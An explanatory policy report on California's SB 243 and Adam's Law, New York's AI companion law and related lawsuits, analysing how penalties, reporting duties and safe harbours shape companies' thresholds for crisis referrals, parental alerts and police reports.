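### SB 243 and New York's companion law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025. The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for customer service or work, some video game characters and simple smart speakers. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot, because people don't use it only for work.

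New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers AI systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversations, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

Both laws forbid companies to offer such a chatbot without a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include referring them to a crisis service, such as a helpline. This duty depends on what the user expresses, and neither law sets a probability of danger at which it begins, so a dark joke might trigger it.

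In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*.

The maximum penalty in New York is about $5.5 million a year, whether the chatbot misses one suicidal user or 100,000. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires only "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal users, so a company with a decent protocol might not be breaking the law when its chatbot misses one. The law therefore gives companies a good reason to have a detector but little reason to choose one threshold over another.

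California's penalty could matter more, but it is unclear what counts as one violation. If a user sent 377 suicidal messages, the number of flagged messages in the Raine complaint, and never saw a helpline number, the minimum penalty could be $377,000 if each message counts as a violation or $1,000 if they count as one. A company could also argue that it maintained a protocol, as the law requires, and that a single failure of the protocol isn't a violation.

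Even a small chance of paying $1,000 could lead a company to set a very low threshold for showing a helpline message. Suppose annoying a user with a needless message costs the company a tenth of a cent, and one missed case in 1,000 leads to a successful claim for $1,000, so that each missed case costs $1 on average. The company would then show the message whenever the risk was above about 0.1%, compared with the threshold of about 0.5% that users wanted in the first helpline example.

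Showing a few more phone numbers does little harm, but another part of SB 243 might encourage companies to have their chatbots end conversations with people in distress after giving them a number. The law requires companies to report their protocols for prohibiting "a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, this wording could cover asking whether someone is suicidal, which clinicians in the VERA-MH study wanted chatbots to do more often.

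### Adam's Law

California amended SB 243 in September 2026 by passing SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The new law keeps the duty to refer users of any age to a crisis service and adds duties for companies that let children use their chatbots. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law also removes SB 243's protections for known minors, such as a break reminder every three hours. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so these protections may lapse for six months before their replacements begin.

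If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things:

- Notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and the notice doesn't risk serious harm to the child. The company must also tell the child.
- Give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis helpline.

California's chatbot law lets companies provide a helpline connection instead of alerting parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that they will have to alert parents. The law requires companies to notify a parent, where practicable, only if they know that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

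An earlier draft was much stricter. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of the child's account showing a "substantial risk" of harm. If a company read "substantial" as 10% and the final law's "credible and imminent" as 50%, the implied cost ratio would be 9 to 1 under the draft and 1 to 1 under the final law. Companies can still alert parents at lower levels of risk, since the law sets only a minimum.

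"Imminent" could exclude a child who is in danger over several months, just as OpenAI's criterion for police reports could exclude an attacker whose plans develop slowly. The duty also depends on the company itself determining that a threat is credible and imminent. A company that rarely reviews conversations will rarely make that determination, though a family could still sue over an inadequate protocol.

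The rules on evidence add a small incentive against parental alerts. A company that sends one must keep the record of the conversation for at least three years, and that record might later help a family sue. Choosing the helpline connection doesn't by itself trigger this duty.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages over failures in the crisis protocol and several other protections. According to Lecher, OpenAI supported the law. OpenAI's parental alerts already provide one of the two permitted responses, so complying with this part of the law should cost the company little.

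New York's law hadn't changed by June 2026, when the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) still dated its latest revision to November 2025.

### Does any law penalise false alarms?

Adam's Law comes closest to penalising harm caused by an alert. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess several kinds of harm to children, including "a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights", and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An alert that led a hostile father to discover that his son was gay might qualify as such an intrusion. But only public prosecutors can sue over a failure in this assessment.

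The exception for notices that risk serious harm to the child could also prevent some damaging alerts. It clearly lets a company withhold such an alert, but it is less clear that it forbids sending one. And a child usually needs an adult's help to sue. In an abusive home, that adult may be the parent who received the alert.

Adam's Law also restricts how companies use and share children's personal information, but it allows any use or sharing necessary to protect users' safety. A company that raised a false alarm in good faith would probably rely on that exception.

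The main federal limit on reports to police is the Stored Communications Act. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* explains that the Act generally stops providers of electronic communication services from giving customers' data to the government. Providers may share the data if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. The Act could therefore penalise a reckless report but not an honest mistake. How far it covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

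| Duty | Error it penalises | Who can sue, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243: refer suicidal users to a crisis service | Missed cases | Injured people, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| SB 243: report the number of referrals | Neither | Injured people, in theory |
| New York: detect and refer suicidal users | Missed cases, if efforts were unreasonable | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
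| Adam's Law: act on a credible and imminent threat | Missed cases | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child; families, for actual damages |
| Adam's Law: assess and reduce risks to children | Missed cases and possibly false alarms | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child |
| Stored Communications Act: limits on disclosure | False alarms without a good-faith belief in an emergency | Users, for damages |

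Equal penalties for the two errors wouldn't solve the problem, because a company that paid $5,000 for either one, and had no other costs, would act only when the risk was above 50%. Penalties would have to reflect the harm of each error, so a company should pay almost nothing for a needless helpline message and much more for a needless police visit.

### Counting crisis referrals

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The Office will publish the figures, which may attract attention but will be very weak evidence of whether a threshold is right.

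Suppose three companies each have 10 million users, of whom 15,000 are in danger, and nobody gets more than one referral.

| Company | People in danger who get a referral | Needless referrals | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14,000 | 986,000 | 1,000,000 |
| B | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |
| C | 7,500 | 92,500 | 100,000 |

Company B is the best, since it finds as many people in danger as A with far fewer false alarms. But A reports ten times as many referrals as B, and by that measure B looks no better than C, which misses half the people in danger.

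If the public treats a high number of referrals as a sign of care, companies have a reason to send needless ones. They may instead fear headlines about how many suicidal people use their chatbots, which would be a reason to send fewer. Neither pressure reflects the harm done by needless or missed referrals. The total also counts notifications, not people. OpenAI says ChatGPT suggested that Adam Raine seek help more than 100 times before his death, and each suggestion could have counted as a referral.

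An earlier draft of the bill would have required a count of the times a company detected suicidal ideation, according to the California Legislature's comparison of versions. That count has the same weakness. The draft also required regular third-party audits, which might have revealed the error rates. According to a later analysis for the Legislature, self-reporting replaced the audits, and the bill lost some support after this and other changes.

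Under the final law, a company's report may include "only the information listed", which is the number of referrals and descriptions of protocols. This protects personal information, but on a strict reading it also excludes figures on precision. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on how to do this.

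Four other figures would be much more useful:

- **Precision.** If clinicians read 400 randomly chosen referrals, they could estimate it to within about five percentage points.
- **Precision just above the threshold.** This shows how many false alarms a slightly higher threshold would avoid for each extra case it missed.
- **Sensitivity.** Estimating it to within ten points takes about 96 real cases. At a base rate of 0.15%, a random sample would need about 64,000 accounts. Fewer would be enough if clinicians read more of the high-scoring ones.
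- **Outcomes.** A company could report how many different people received a referral, how many contacted the service, and how many said later that it had helped.

Collecting these figures would intrude on users' privacy because clinicians would have to read their conversations. Companies could ask for volunteers, as the researchers who audited Ash did.

Adam's Law brings back independent audits for children's chatbots. The first are due by January 2029, and companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Auditors must describe how a company tested its protections, but the law doesn't require them to publish error rates.

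### Lawsuits and investigations

The lawsuits are probably a bigger financial threat than the statutory penalties. After the Raines sued OpenAI, seven more cases against it followed in November 2025. The Superior Court of California's coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists several of them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion behind the order discusses eight cases. Five are over a death, including the Raines' case and four involving people who died aged 17 to 48.

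Families have kept suing. In October 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

State governments have joined in:

- Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices.
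- Later that month, several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about users' safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".
- On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

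*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the states it had already built protections for children. It also describes Meta's $18 billion settlement in August over children's safety on social media. A company that expects a case on that scale will worry about much more than $1,000 per missed referral.

The legal theory behind a case affects which costs a court considers. The eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI could answer that complaint by improving its detectors or by making more modest claims about them.

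Many of the families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on a test that requires a product to be as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. A jury applying that test has little reason to consider users whom a more cautious chatbot would bother. California's other test for defective design weighs the design's risks against its benefits and takes into account the drawbacks of a safer alternative. False alarms could count under that test, much as they would under a complete version of Judge Hand's negligence test.

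A newer legal theory might discourage companies from offering protection at all. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking, under which someone who chooses to protect another person must do so with reasonable care. If courts accept this theory, a company with a poor alert system could face more liability than a company with none.

Two rulings in April 2026 went against OpenAI, but neither decided whether a chatbot is a product or owes anyone a duty of care. In a case over a man who killed his mother and himself, a federal judge ruled that similar cases in state court did not justify dismissing or pausing the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

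In the other case, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended for about three weeks. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that his ex-girlfriend had sued OpenAI, saying she was in immediate danger. OpenAI loses very little by keeping an account closed, so it had little reason of its own to argue that the man might be harmless.

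None of these suits is about a needless refusal, alert or police report. The pupils in Lawrence, Kansas, could bring constitutional claims because a public school district is part of the government, but users of a private chatbot generally can't.

### Should companies have to report threats?

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Van Dort wrote that no American law requires companies to report serious threats of violence to the police, and proposed one modelled on the rules for child sexual abuse material. Companies that learn of such material must report it to a national tipline, which passes reports on to the police. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. Under Van Dort's proposal, a similar tipline would receive content that companies' software flags as a serious threat, and independent experts would decide whether to tell the police.

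The main advantage is that the experts wouldn't share the company's worries about staff costs or its brand. They could also combine reports from several companies, which might help when a banned user moves to another chatbot. Van Dort acknowledges that the law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was imminent.

But if companies are fined only for missed reports, they could overwhelm the tipline. Suppose a report costs the company $10 in staff time, and failing to report a future attacker has a 10% chance of leading to an $850,000 fine. The company would report anyone whose risk was above about 0.01%. In the earlier hypothetical, about one flagged user in 890 was planning an attack, a risk of 0.11%, so the company would forward all 80,000 flags each quarter. The experts would then have to do the work that the company's reviewers do now.

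The comparison with child abuse images is also imperfect. An expert can usually tell from an image whether it is illegal, but the same violent paragraph could come from a novelist or a killer. The existing law on these images applies only to material that companies know about and doesn't require them to search for it. A chatbot law with the same limits would give companies a reason to monitor less.

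A refundable fee could reduce excessive reporting. If the company paid $200 for each report and got the money back when the experts found the report reasonable, it would have to screen its flags before sending them. The fee would make the company pay part of the cost of false alarms, which a fine for missed reports can't do.

Van Dort cites the European Union's Digital Services Act as a precedent for a wider duty. The Act's reporting rule covers suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, so it doesn't require companies to report suicidal users, and it may not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

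### Protection for good-faith decisions

Another option is a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it acts in good faith. The Stored Communications Act already allows good-faith reports in emergencies, and California therapists gain immunity by warning both the victim and the police.

A safe harbour for reports could help if companies report too rarely. In the earlier example of a police visit, a company that bore half the loss from a false alarm had a threshold of 50%. If legal protection cut that share to 5%, the threshold would fall to about 9%, much closer to the 2% threshold when everyone's losses are counted. But if the company bore none of the loss from false alarms, it would report everyone.

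A safe harbour might have little effect, because it wouldn't remove staff costs or the fear of a scandal, which probably deter companies more than lawsuits do. It would also leave innocent people without compensation when a company carelessly reports them.

A safe harbour could also protect decisions not to report. This would help reviewers who made a reasonable judgement about a 0.1% risk and were unlucky. But if the company then bore 0.1% of the loss from a missed attack instead of 1%, the threshold in the example would go back up to 50%. The company would also have less reason to improve its detectors.

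The case for protecting both decisions would be stronger if a legislature protected only companies that publish the rates of both errors and let outside experts check a sample of their decisions. At present, a company that publishes its miss rate mostly helps the people suing it.
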